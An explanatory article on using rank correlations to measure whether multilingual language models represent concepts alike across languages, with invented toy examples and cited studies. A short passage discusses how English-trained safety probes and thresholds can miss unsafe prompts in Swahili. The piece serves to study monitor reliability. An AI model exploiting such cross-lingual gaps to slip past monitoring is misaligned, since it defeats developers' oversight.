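# Are concept representations in multilingual language models stable across languages? Measuring it with rank correlation

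## What would it mean for a model to represent the same item alike in two languages?

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages, with a single set of weights for all of them. The model turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and does all further computation on these vectors. The English "dog" yields one vector, the French "chien" another and the Swahili "mbwa" a third. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model maps "cat" and "chat" to one internal representation of the animal or keeps a separate one for each language. Researchers often answer this kind of question with a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree. But the correlation means little until they decide what counts as the same representation, and there are several possible definitions.

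### From text to hidden states

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The cuts rarely match across languages. In the French word for cloud, "nuage", the first token may be just "nu". An embedding layer then turns each token into a vector of fixed length: 768 numbers in XLM-R, an older multilingual model, and several thousand in larger ones. After that come the layers, 32 of them in a mid-sized model such as Llama 2 7B. In a model that writes text from left to right, each layer computes an update from the vectors at the current token and all earlier ones, and adds it to what is already there:

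state after layer j = state after layer j − 1 + update from layer j

The vector at a given token after a given layer is called the hidden state, and the running sum from layer to layer is called the residual stream. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token from the hidden state after the last layer.

"Mbwa" has a hidden state at every layer, and the states for a word and its translation may be similar at one layer and differ at another. The state also depends on the text before the word. When a word spans several tokens, researchers have to choose which token's state to use. Dumas and colleagues use the last token's, where they expect the model to have stored the meaning of the whole word.

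### Items, concepts and probes

An item, the unit compared across languages, is a word, phrase or sentence together with its translations. "Dog" and "mbwa" belong to one item. A concept, in the sense used for directions and probes, is a quality by which items differ, such as danger or size. The glossary *What we mean when we say semantic* calls this a semantic dimension and gives the example of the capacity for inflicting harm, which distinguishes an axe from a spoon. Language also influences the hidden state, separately from item and concept. Researchers use "concept" loosely, though. Dumas and colleagues call CAT itself a concept, and distinguish it from its version in one language and from the words for that version (German has both "Katze" and "Kater").

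A concept direction is a direction in the space of hidden states along which a concept varies. The idea rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all features are.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, built such a direction from older word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context. For size, they subtracted each of three "small" vectors (small, little, tiny) from each of three "large" vectors (large, big, huge) and averaged the nine differences. An animal's position on this line is the inner product of its vector with the direction, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A danger line runs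 from "safe" to "dangerous" in the same way. Horse and tiger come out close together on size, although they may lie well apart in the full space. With hidden states, researchers commonly subtract the average over examples that lack the quality from the average over examples that have it.

To compare two vectors, or two directions, most studies use cosine similarity, the inner product divided by both lengths:

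cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It depends on where the origin is, but not on the vectors' lengths.

A probe is a simple classifier or projection that reads a concept off hidden states. The usual classifier is logistic regression,

probability = σ(w · h + b),

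where h is the hidden state, w a list of weights, b a constant that sets the threshold, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), for instance, a probe at the middle layer separates grammatical from ungrammatical verb agreement, and transfer is the accuracy of one language's probe on another language. A probe's weights and a concept direction look interchangeable, since both are lists of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why they are not. Stretch the space to twice its width along one axis, and a displacement along that axis doubles, while the probe's weight for the axis must halve if the readings are to stay as they were.

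Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, note that researchers almost always extract directions from English and assume that they generalise. In their own test of one such direction, Swahili was the language least aligned with English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines a typical case, in which a probe is trained to separate safe from unsafe prompts in English and then applied unchanged to other languages. A developer who monitors a model this way assumes that the probe will classify a threat in Swahili as it would a threat in English. If it doesn't, the monitor gives no warning. A probe can also learn the wrong thing. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language proficiency had picked up on the language and topic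 of the texts.

### Five senses of "the same"

A representation that is stable across languages is always stable in some particular sense. Yao and colleagues argue more generally that anyone making a claim about representations has to specify which changes are only changes of description. Five senses of stability cover most of what researchers claim about languages. Four are geometric and run roughly from strict to loose. The fifth concerns how a hidden state affects the model's output, and needs a separate test.

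Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, so that each word was a point in a plane, with the horizontal number measuring size and the vertical one measuring danger. The positions here are invented, and real hidden states have no labels on their axes.

| Item | English | Swahili, shifted | Swahili, shifted and turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse / panya | (1, 1) | (21, 5) | (26, 4) |
| dog / mbwa | (3, 3) | (23, 7) | (24, 6) |
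| horse / farasi | (6, 2) | (26, 6) | (25, 9) |
| lion / simba | (6, 6) | (26, 10) | (21, 9) |

**The same place.** On the strictest reading, "mbwa" would be at (3, 3), the same point as "dog", and the other three pairs would match in the same way. This requirement makes sense only because both languages run through one model and share its axes. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) plotted English and Spanish words for numbers and animals in a plane and found similar arrangements. However, their vectors came from a separate model for each language, and they rotated the plots by hand to make the similarity easier to see.

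Exact coincidence is too much to expect in practice, so one asks for closeness instead, and then it matters what the translation has to be closer than. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, give two standards. Weak alignment requires that the nearest word in the other language be the translation. Strong alignment requires the translation to be nearer than the other words of the same language as well. (The terms are not settled. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), weak alignment means that similarity rises with relatedness in meaning.)

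**The same place after one shift or rotation per language.** Suppose every Swahili point is moved 20 units to the right and 4 up, which gives the middle column of positions. "Dog" and "mbwa" no longer share a place. They are now about 20 units apart, while no two words of the same language are more than about 7 apart, so the two languages occupy separate regions. The nearest Swahili word to "dog" is "panya" (mouse) by distance and "simba" (lion) by cosine, so even weak alignment fails. The cosine between "mbwa" and "dog" is 0.88, and the cosine between "mbwa" and "horse" is almost exactly 1. But the Swahili animals still have exactly the same positions relative to one another as the English ones. In both languages, mouse is 2.8 units from dog and horse is 4 units from lion.

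Subtracting each language's average from its words, (4, 3) for English and (24, 7) for Swahili, makes the two sets of points coincide again. Yao and colleagues observe that cosine taken after such a subtraction can be unaffected by a shift that would change the raw cosine. Something similar happens in real models. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, compared 88 languages in XLM-R and found that they occupy similar subspaces once each language's mean is subtracted, particularly in the middle layers.

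The last column also rotates the Swahili points a quarter turn about their average. This too keeps the distances within Swahili the same, but subtracting the averages is no longer enough to match the two languages, and one also has to rotate the points back. The same rotation must apply to every Swahili word, because a separate correction for each word could make any set of points match any other.

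A correction that is too flexible causes the same trouble. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe what each kind of correction preserves. A shift keeps distances but not angles measured from the zero point; a rotation keeps both; uniform scaling keeps angles and multiplies every distance by the same factor; an arbitrary invertible linear map generally keeps neither. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a measure should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling. The case against ignoring more is strong when there are few items, because a linear map can carry almost any set of vectors onto any other if the space has more dimensions than there are items. Thirty animals in a space of 4,000 dimensions would match regardless of what the model had learned.

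**The same relations to other items.** One can also compare the distances between items instead of their positions, asking, for example, whether mouse is closer to dog than to horse in both languages. Four animals give six distances in each language, and one checks whether the two lists agree. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists have used to compare monkey and human brains.

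This sense is more tolerant than the previous one because it requires only that the two lists of distances be in the same order. If the distances had to be equal, the two senses would be the same, because some shift and rotation (or mirror image) would then lay one set of points on the other. If "simba" in the shifted Swahili points moves from (26, 10) to (27, 10), no shift, rotation or rescaling fits all four points, but the six distances are still in the same order as in English, from mouse and dog, the closest pair, to mouse and lion, the farthest.

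The relations between items also depend on the share of neurons that encodes each signal. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that encodes a signal A in 99% of its neurons and a signal B in 1%, and another with the proportions reversed. RSA would give the two a low similarity score, although they contain the same information.

**The same order along a concept direction.** This sense considers only one quality at a time. Ordered by height, the English animals run from harmless to dangerous as mouse, horse, dog, lion, and the shifted Swahili ones have the same order. If "panya" (mouse) moved five units to the right, it would lie just below "farasi" (horse). The relations would then be wrong, because the mouse's nearest neighbour would be a horse, but the order by danger would stay the same because no height had changed. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*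 (2026) reports this kind of agreement for the difficulty of problems, whose ranking stays the same across translations.

An English probe can fail in another language even when the order of the items is preserved. A probe that marks anything above 4.5 as dangerous picks out only the lion in English, but it marks all four animals, including the mouse, on the shifted Swahili points. Hämmerl and colleagues treat a classifier's success in a second language as a separate view of alignment, because a classifier can use whichever part of the space is helpful and need not depend on overall similarity.

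The result also depends on which language the direction comes from. Along the English danger direction, the turned Swahili animals fall in order of size, with mouse first, then dog, then horse and lion tied. A direction built from the Swahili words for "safe" and "dangerous" would have turned with the animals, so it would rank them correctly by danger. The relations between items can therefore match perfectly across the two languages even when the English direction fails to rank the Swahili items by danger. Someone whose tools are all in English needs the English direction to work on Swahili items, and a separate Swahili direction that gives the same ranking doesn't help them.

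Two representations can be considered alike if they have the same effect on the model's output. Researchers can test this with activation patching. For example, while the model translates "dog" into French, they can replace the hidden state for "dog" with the one for "mbwa" from another run and see whether the model still produces "chien". If the two vectors were identical, the swap would change nothing. If they differ, the distance between them is a poor guide to the effect, because later layers may respond strongly to a small difference along one axis and ignore a large difference along another. The shift between languages, for example, leaves the relations among the animals unchanged but can still affect the output. Chang and colleagues could make XLM-R predict words of another language by adding the difference between the two languages' means.

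We also can't infer from a model's answers that its vectors are alike across languages. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare the situation to sorting algorithms, which return the same sorted list through very different steps. A model could answer every question about dogs correctly in both English and Swahili even if its representations of dogs in the two languages were unrelated.

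## How is a rank correlation turned into a stability score?

Two of the senses of stability concern order. In one, items keep the same order along a concept direction across languages, and in the other, they keep the same relations to other items. A rank correlation suits both because it compares the order of the numbers in two lists and ignores their values. But researchers can apply it to different kinds of lists, so at least three scores fit the description "Spearman's rho between two languages", and these can give completely different results for the same hidden states.

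### Spearman's rho

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. For n pairs of values x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Spearman's rho is r computed on ranks, where the smallest value in each list becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and so on. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* explains, rho is 1 whenever one variable always rises with the other, even if the points don't lie on a line. It is −1 when one always falls as the other rises.

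If no two values in a list are equal, there is a shortcut:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The shortcut works because both lists contain exactly the numbers 1 to n and so have the same spread, n(n² − 1)/12. The sum of the d² values equals twice that spread minus twice the numerator of r, and solving for r gives the formula.

Tied items share the average of the ranks they would have occupied. For example, among the four invented Swahili animals after the quarter turn, horse and lion tie for the highest position on the English danger direction, so each gets 3.5, the average of ranks 3 and 4. In the English order (mouse, horse, dog, lion), the Swahili ranks are 1, 3.5, 2, 3.5. Pearson's formula on these ranks gives 0.632. The shortcut gives 0.65, which is slightly too high because it assumes the full spread of ranks, and the tie reduces that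 spread.

### The ordering score: one number per concept direction

The ordering score measures whether a concept direction puts the items in the same order in two languages.

1. Fix a layer, a token position and a set of items with their translations.
2. Choose the direction: either the English one for both languages, or a separate one for each language, built from that language's own words.
3. Take the inner product of every hidden state with the direction. This is the item's position.
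4. Rank the items by position within each language.
5. Compute rho across the items.

The result describes one direction in one pair of languages and can't be used to judge any single item. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, followed nearly the same steps within one language, with human ratings in place of the second language. To get a size scale for animals, they subtracted the model's representation of an ant from that of a whale, compared the other animals with the difference vector, and correlated the resulting order with people's size ratings. They did this for 52 combinations of a category and a feature.

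Suppose six animals have the following ranks for danger in three languages. The ranks are again invented.

| Animal | English | Swahili | French | Sum of ranks | Standard deviation of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.47 |
| sheep | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.82 |
| horse | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.47 |
| dog | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 0.47 |
| wolf | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 0.82 |
| lion | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 0.47 |

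Between English and Swahili, sheep and horse change places, and so do wolf and lion. Four animals move by one rank each, so Σd² = 4 and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.886

English and French also give 0.886. Swahili and French differ more, with Σd² = 12 and ρ = 0.657. The mean over the three pairs is 0.81.

Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance, summarises all the languages at once. If the languages agree, some animals collect low ranks everywhere and others collect high ones, so the sums of ranks spread out. If they disagree, the sums bunch together around their average, here 10.5. With S for the sum of squared deviations from that average and m for the number of languages,

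W = 12·S / (m²(n³ − n)) = (12 × 137.5)/(9 × 210) = 0.873

W runs from 0 to 1. It contains the same information as the mean pairwise rho, because without ties

W = (1 + (m − 1)·mean ρ) / m

and (1 + 2 × 0.81)/3 is indeed 0.873. The identity matters for reading published figures. A mean rho of zero gives W = 0.5 with two languages and W = 0.09 with eleven, so values of W from studies with different numbers of languages are not comparable until one converts them.

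Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, report both figures for translated test questions, not for hidden states. They used the right and wrong answers of about a hundred models to estimate how difficult each question was in each language and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones. For difficulty on a set of maths questions in eleven languages, W was 0.544 and the mean rho was 0.498. For sharpness of separation, in the most elaborate of their statistical models, W was 0.180 and the mean rho was only 0.098, which is weaker agreement than a reader might infer from W alone.

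The standard deviation of an item's rank across languages identifies the items that cause the disagreement, which W and rho do not. In the animal example, sheep and wolf, the two animals that take three different ranks in three languages, have the highest values. The column breaks W down by item. The squared standard deviations, calculated with the number of languages as the divisor, average 0.37, which equals (1 − W)(n² − 1)/12.

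For difficulty, Dhar and colleagues found a mean deviation of 48.5 places among 250 maths questions, with deviations for individual questions ranging from 2.8 to 91.8. Random shuffling in each language would give a mean of about 70. The questions' ranks are therefore more stable than chance on average, though some questions move across most of the range. Items at the ends of a ranking need careful interpretation because they can move in only one direction. So do items in a crowded stretch, where a tiny change in position can move an item past several neighbours.

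The ordering score doesn't change if a shift between languages adds the same amount to every position, because the ranks stay the same. The same is true of multiplying the positions by a positive number, or of any other transformation that keeps larger values larger. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, rely on this when they search for texts that express a concept. They rank texts on one concept at a time, so a constant offset in that concept's readings doesn't affect which texts rank highest. When they compare several concepts, they have to standardise the readings first, because the centres and scales may differ.

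Unlike the ordering score, an English threshold is affected by shifts and changes of scale. A shift made one flag even the Swahili mouse, and a change of scale can make one miss the lion. Suppose the English positions of the six animals are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9, and a monitor flags anything above 5, which means the dog, wolf and lion. If the Swahili positions are half as large, the ordering score is 1, but the highest position is 4.5, so the monitor flags nothing. An ordering score of 1 therefore supports using the direction to sort Swahili items from safest to most dangerous, but not using the English threshold on them.

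The score also ignores everything at right angles to the direction, and it depends on the choice in step 2. The turned Swahili animals score 0.63 on the English danger direction but 1 on a Swahili direction. Readers therefore need to know which language's direction a study used to interpret its ordering score.

### The profile score: one number per item

The profile score compares an item's relations to a list of anchors, which are reference items with a translation in every language.

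1. Choose the anchors.
2. Subtract each language's average hidden state from all the states in that language.
3. Within each language, compute the similarity of the item to every anchor, usually as a cosine.
4. Rank the anchors by similarity to the item.
5. Compute rho across the anchors.

The correlation compares the English and Swahili rankings, not the vectors themselves, and the result describes one item in one pair of languages. In this invented example, the most similar of the five anchors has rank 1.

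| Anchor | English "dog" | Swahili "mbwa" | English "bat" | Swahili "popo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| horse | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| owl | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| stick | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| stone | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

For "dog", the anchors rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in English and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 in Swahili. The squared differences sum to 4, so the score is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For "bat", with the anchors in their English order (stick, cat, stone, owl, horse), the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in English and 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 in Swahili. The squared differences sum to 26, so the score is −0.3. A plausible reason is that English "bat" also means a piece of sports equipment, which brings its representation closer to that of "stick", while Swahili "popo" means only the animal.

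Subtracting the averages in step 2 is essential if the similarity is a cosine. For the shifted Swahili animals, a profile based on distance gives every animal a score of 1, but one based on raw cosines gives "dog" a score of 0. In English, mouse and lion lie in the same direction from the origin as dog, and horse doesn't, so mouse and lion tie as the most similar to dog. After the shift, the order of similarity to dog is mouse, horse, lion.

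The anchors can differ between items. Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024), in *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment*, take a word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language and look up their translations in the other. The result depends on which language supplies the list, because the neighbours of English "rise" are not all neighbours of its Finnish counterpart. Karidi and colleagues therefore average the two directions. They use Pearson's coefficient, as do Thompson and colleagues, whose neighbour correlation they build on. A fixed list of anchors avoids the asymmetry, but it gives the order of remote anchors as much weight as that of close ones, so "dog" could lose points because its translation, unlike "dog" itself, is closer to "stone" than to "spoon".

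RSA pools these relations into a single rho, which compares the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items in the two languages. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compare 81 languages this way. Because rho describes the whole set, it can easily hide an item whose relations differ between the languages. Each item is in only 2/n of the pairs, so with 100 items, a word whose relations are completely scrambled affects only 2% of the distances.

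Scherbakov and colleagues computed both kinds of figure for that reason, although they compared three language models rather than languages. They used 1,036 concept vectors, each built from stories that show a quality, such as honesty, and stories that show its opposite. The models agreed closely across the full table of 536,130 pairs. The researchers then took each concept's cosines to the other 1,035 and correlated them between models, which gave a median of 0.987. "Active listening" scored above 0.994, but "exact closed-form solution" scored only 0.868, a difference that can't be seen in the pooled figure.

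RSA differs from the average of the profile scores, too, because it compares more pairs of distances. A profile score compares only distances that share an item, such as dog to mouse and dog to lion. RSA also compares distances with no item in common, such as mouse to horse and dog to lion. If "simba" in the shifted Swahili points moves from (26, 10) to (27, 10.5), the distances from each animal to the other three stay in the English order, so every profile score based on distance is 1. But dog and lion are now farther apart than mouse and horse, the reverse of the English order, and RSA drops to 0.94.

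With more than two languages, an item's overall score is its mean profile score over all pairs of languages (three pairs for three languages, 45 for ten). The mean may not describe any pair well. If the French word for "bat" had the same profile as "popo", the three pairs would score −0.3, −0.3 and 1, with a mean of 0.13. Two of the languages would agree perfectly and English would differ from both, but the mean alone could be mistaken for weak agreement among all three.

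Averaging ordering scores has the same effect. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) ranks 16 items about emotionality by the gap between female and male in a model's outputs, then correlates the rankings across English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. For Claude, the mean correlation over the six language pairs is 0.351, but the individual correlations range from 0.052 for Korean and Chinese to 0.827 for English and Japanese.

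After each language's average is subtracted, the profile score is unaffected by shifts, rotations of the whole space and uniform scaling, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on English will work in Swahili. The score also depends on the anchors being stable. A poor translation of the anchor "stick", for example, slightly lowers every item's score and makes the items look less stable than they are.

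### The coordinate score: one number per item, from the axes themselves

The coordinate score compares an item's two vectors number by number.

1. Take the item's hidden state in each language, at the same layer.
2. Rank the numbers within each vector, from smallest to largest.
3. Compute rho across the dimensions of the hidden state.

The n in the formula is now the length of the vector, 768 or several thousand. Like the profile score, the result describes one item in one pair of languages, so "Spearman correlation per word" could mean either score.

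The idea comes from work on older word vectors. In *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) proposed treating a vector of 300 numbers as 300 observations of one variable. Cosine similarity then equals Pearson's correlation when the numbers in each vector average zero, as they nearly do in the word vectors the paper examined. Pearson's correlation is sensitive to outliers, so the researchers also tried Spearman's. For GloVe vectors, most of which contain a few extreme values, agreement with human similarity ratings on one standard list of word pairs rose from 40.8 to 46.0 (correlation × 100). For word2vec vectors, which have no such outliers, it fell from 44.2 to 43.9. The gain depended on how the values in the vectors were distributed, which may be why Santus, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Rank-Based Similarity Metric for Word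 Embeddings*, had found their rank-based measure about level with cosine at judging similarity.

Unlike the ordering and profile scores, the coordinate score depends on the axes. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) have a cosine of 0.93 and a coordinate score of 0.5. Rotating both by a quarter turn in the plane of the first two axes gives (−2, 1, 3) and (−1, 2, 3), which leaves the cosine unchanged but raises the coordinate score to 1. Within a single model, both languages at least share the same axes. Between two models the score is meaningless, so Scherbakov and colleagues, whose models differ in width and basis, compared relations among concepts instead.

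A more serious problem is that the score can be high for unrelated items. Each dimension of a hidden state has a typical level that stays roughly the same whatever the text. Suppose six dimensions have average levels of −40, −10, 0, 5, 20 and 90. English "dog" differs from these averages by +2, −3, +1, −1, +3 and −2, and Swahili "jiwe" (stone) differs by the opposite amounts. Both words still rank the six dimensions in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1.

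| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 | Dim. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | −38 | −13 | 1 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| "jiwe" (stone) | −42 | −7 | −1 | 6 | 17 | 92 |

Both vectors rise from left to right, so the coordinate score is 1. Subtracting the averages changes it to −1. The first score reflected the model's average activation pattern, not anything specific to dogs or stones.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five dimensions dominate cosine similarity in the later layers of several language models. In the last layer of one of them, XLNet, a single dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Ranking the values limits the influence of such a dimension, because a value of 180 counts only as the highest rank. In their tests, ranking brought similarity scores closer to human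 judgments in every layer of every model.

But ranking removes only the size of the extreme values. Timkey and van Schijndel note that dimensions with such values still tend to take the top or bottom ranks, and in the example above the inflation comes from all six dimensions together. The most successful correction they tried was subtracting the average and dividing each dimension by its standard deviation. A study that uses the coordinate score should at least subtract the average and report the scores of mismatched pairs such as "dog" and "jiwe". If "dog" and "mbwa" get 0.9 but "dog" and "jiwe" get 0.88, the 0.9 is not evidence of a shared meaning.

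Some studies use one rank correlation inside another. Xu and colleagues first used Spearman's rho across dimensions to measure how similar two concepts are, then Spearman's rho across pairs of concepts to measure how similar two spaces are. The second step is ordinary RSA, but the first depends on the axes, so rotating one space can change the final score. This would not happen if the first step used cosine similarity.

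The three scores respond as follows to changes in the hidden states. The entries hold if the profile score uses cosines after centring and the directions are recomputed from the changed states.

| Change | Ordering score | Profile score | Coordinate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector added to every Swahili state | no effect | no effect | changes, unless one subtracts each language's average |
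| Every Swahili state doubled | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Swahili states rotated, English ones not | changes with an English direction, not with a Swahili one | no effect | changes |
| Both languages rotated together | no effect | no effect | changes |

### When to use ranks, and what they lose

Pearson's correlation is unaffected by a shift or a change of scale. Using ranks also protects against curved relationships and outliers. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) gives both as reasons for choosing Spearman's rho, along with its aim of ranking language pairs.

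Protection against outliers can change the conclusion. Suppose six items have positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 50 in English, and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 50 in Swahili. Five of the six are in reverse order, but Pearson's correlation is 0.99 because the one extreme item almost entirely determines the fitted line. Spearman's rho, which uses only the ranks, is −0.14.

In the opposite case, four items have positions 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 8 in English, and 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 8 in Swahili. For practical purposes, the languages agree that three items are harmless and one is dangerous, and Pearson's correlation is above 0.999. Spearman's rho is only 0.2, because swapping the first and third items lowers it by the same amount however close their positions are. Ranks discard the size of the gaps between positions, which sometimes matters. It is therefore sensible to compute both coefficients and, where they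 differ, to look at a plot of the positions.

Neither coefficient helps if the list mixes groups that should be separate. For example, three fruits and three weapons might be ranked 1 to 6 for danger in English and 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4 in Swahili. The order is exactly reversed within each group, yet rho over all six is 0.54 because both languages rank the fruits below the weapons. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* warns of a related problem, that pooling results from several models can even reverse the sign of a correlation, so it treats the separate correlation for each model and task as the primary result.

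Both coefficients are also unaffected by a change of scale, which matters to anyone who relies on a cosine threshold. Scherbakov and colleagues plot Spearman's and Pearson's correlations for their concept tables alongside the root-mean-square difference between the cosines themselves. If one model's cosines were all half as large as another's, both correlations would be 1, and only the root-mean-square difference would reflect the change in scale.

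## What must be true of the items and the hidden states for the score to be valid?

Anyone can compute Spearman's rho for two lists of equal length, even if the lists aren't comparable. For the result to measure stability across languages, the English and Swahili lists should differ only in how the model represents the items in each language. Translations, anchors, tokenisation, background similarity and word frequency can also raise or lower the score.

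### Translation equivalence

The Hungarian word "hét" means both "seven" and "week". It is a correct translation of "seven", but when a model processes the word alone, nothing in the input indicates which meaning is intended, so the hidden state will probably reflect both. Its similarities to anchors such as "six" and "month" will then differ from those of English "seven", even if the model represents the number consistently across languages.

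Context can settle which sense a word has, but in a model that processes text from left to right, that context has to come before the word. In "jövő hét" (next week), "jövő" rules out the meaning "seven". In "hét alma" (seven apples), "alma" settles the meaning but comes after "hét", so the state at "hét" is the same as for the word alone.

Linguists say that a language colexifies two concepts when it has one word for both. Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024), in *Aligning Alignments*, turn this into a measure of how well a translation pair matches. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the sets of concepts that the two words cover,

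overlap = ½ · ( |Z₁ ∩ Z₂| / |Z₁| + |Z₁ ∩ Z₂| / |Z₂| )

"Seven" covers one concept and "hét" covers two, so their overlap is ½(1/1 + 1/2) = 0.75. In the study's example, English "rise" and Finnish "nousta" share two concepts, going up and what the sun does in the morning, but "nousta" covers two more, including standing up. Their overlap is ½(2/2 + 2/4), which is also 0.75.

Researchers can use this figure to flag risky items before they compute scores. The filter is crude because it gives rare senses the same weight as common ones and ignores connotations. English "Sunday" and Hebrew "yom rishon" name the same day, but Karidi and colleagues point out that the Hebrew name lacks the religious associations of the English one. They also found that overlap and neighbour-based scores gave different results for individual words, so a high overlap doesn't guarantee a high profile score.

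Competent translators also disagree. *Unstable Grounds for Beautiful Trees* (Snee, Ciucci and colleagues, 2025) compared wordlists that different linguists had compiled independently for the same 70 languages, from nine families. It counted two entries as the same word if the phonetic distance between them was below 0.5, a rule that matched hand annotation almost perfectly for 15 Indo-European languages. On average, a language's two lists had the same word for only 83% of concepts. (The study's 23% figure is the share of entries with identical phonetic transcriptions, which is a poor guide to meaning.) Agreement was 94% for Indo-European languages and 77% for Chinese varieties. The version in SIGTYP's *The 7th Workshop on Research in Computational Linguistic Typology and Multilingual NLP* (2025) adds the range for single languages, from 99% for Russian to 65% for Jeju, a Koreanic language.

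Some of these differences are harmless. For "stand" in Italian, one list has "stare in piedi" and the other just "stare". Others change the meaning. For "big" in Paraguayan Guaraní, one list has the ordinary word and the other a word closer to "huge".

The problem grows with the number of languages. If disagreements were independent, a second set of translators would reproduce all ten translations of an item in 0.83¹⁰, or 16%, of cases. The true share is probably higher, because translators are likely to disagree about a vague concept in many languages at once. But these lists are mostly basic vocabulary, and there is little reason to expect better agreement on a concept such as honesty. The most direct check is to commission two independent translations of the items and compute the score with each. If an item's score changes a lot, the translation is at least partly responsible.

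In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue that some concepts have no faithful translation. Their candidates include honorifics, evidentials (grammatical markers of how the speaker knows something) and expressions such as Mandarin "xīn kǔ le", which acknowledges someone's effort. Its uses depend on the social relation between the speakers, and a translator may render them all as "good job". Hsieh and Lian represent a concept by a cloud of hidden states, one for each sentence in which the word occurs. A mapping from one language's cloud to another's can match the centres while losing the arrangement of the states around them, and averaging each cloud into one vector would hide this loss.

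They describe three ways this can happen: the second language may lack the distinction; the word's meaning may have changed over time, as Mandarin "qíng" moved from "state of affairs" to "feeling"; or the two words may belong to different categories.

As a check, they propose taking a set of sentences that contain the word, translating them into the other language and back, and comparing the distances between the sentences before and after:

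loss = 1 − ρ(distances before, distances after)

This uses RSA to compare a set of texts with the same texts after translation into another language and back. The result is hard to interpret on its own, because a poor translation system would distort the distances even for ordinary words like "dog". Such words should go through the same system for comparison. A low loss doesn't prove equivalence, since a translator might recover a lost distinction from the context when translating back.

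The evidence that such a class of concepts exists is mostly indirect. Hsieh and Lian cite a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten sentences in each of 204 languages. For translation out of English, language family and available resources predicted quality equally well (partial η², a measure of explained variation, was 0.41 for both). Script was not a significant predictor (0.17, p = 0.27). But these results are about whole languages, not particular concepts, and family and resources overlap. It therefore seems best to treat the lack of an equivalent as a hypothesis to test for each item.

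Many studies leave out items that a language has no word for. This is reasonable, but the average score then describes only the translatable part of the vocabulary, so a study should report how many items it dropped.

### The choice of anchors

The invented profiles of "dog" and "bat" show how much a profile score depends on its anchors, since the hidden states are the same in every row.

| Anchors | Score of "dog" | Score of "bat" |
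|---|---|---|
| cat, horse, owl, stick, stone | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| cat, horse, owl, stone | 0.8 | 0 |
| cat, horse, owl | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Stick" is the anchor that reveals the second sense of English "bat", so dropping it removes most of the evidence for that sense. With only animals left, the two words score the same. Adding anchors can also make a word look more stable. Suppose a researcher adds seven tools to the three animals. The tools are all farther from "dog" than any animal is, and their order is the same in both languages. The score of "dog" rises from 0.5 to 0.99, although the order of cat and horse still differs between the languages.

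Any of these sets can be valid. The animals test whether a bat has the same place among animals in both languages, while a broader set tests the word more generally. But if a researcher tries several sets and reports only the best result, the score reflects the choice of anchors. It is safer to fix the list in advance, draw it from several domains and leave out ambiguous words.

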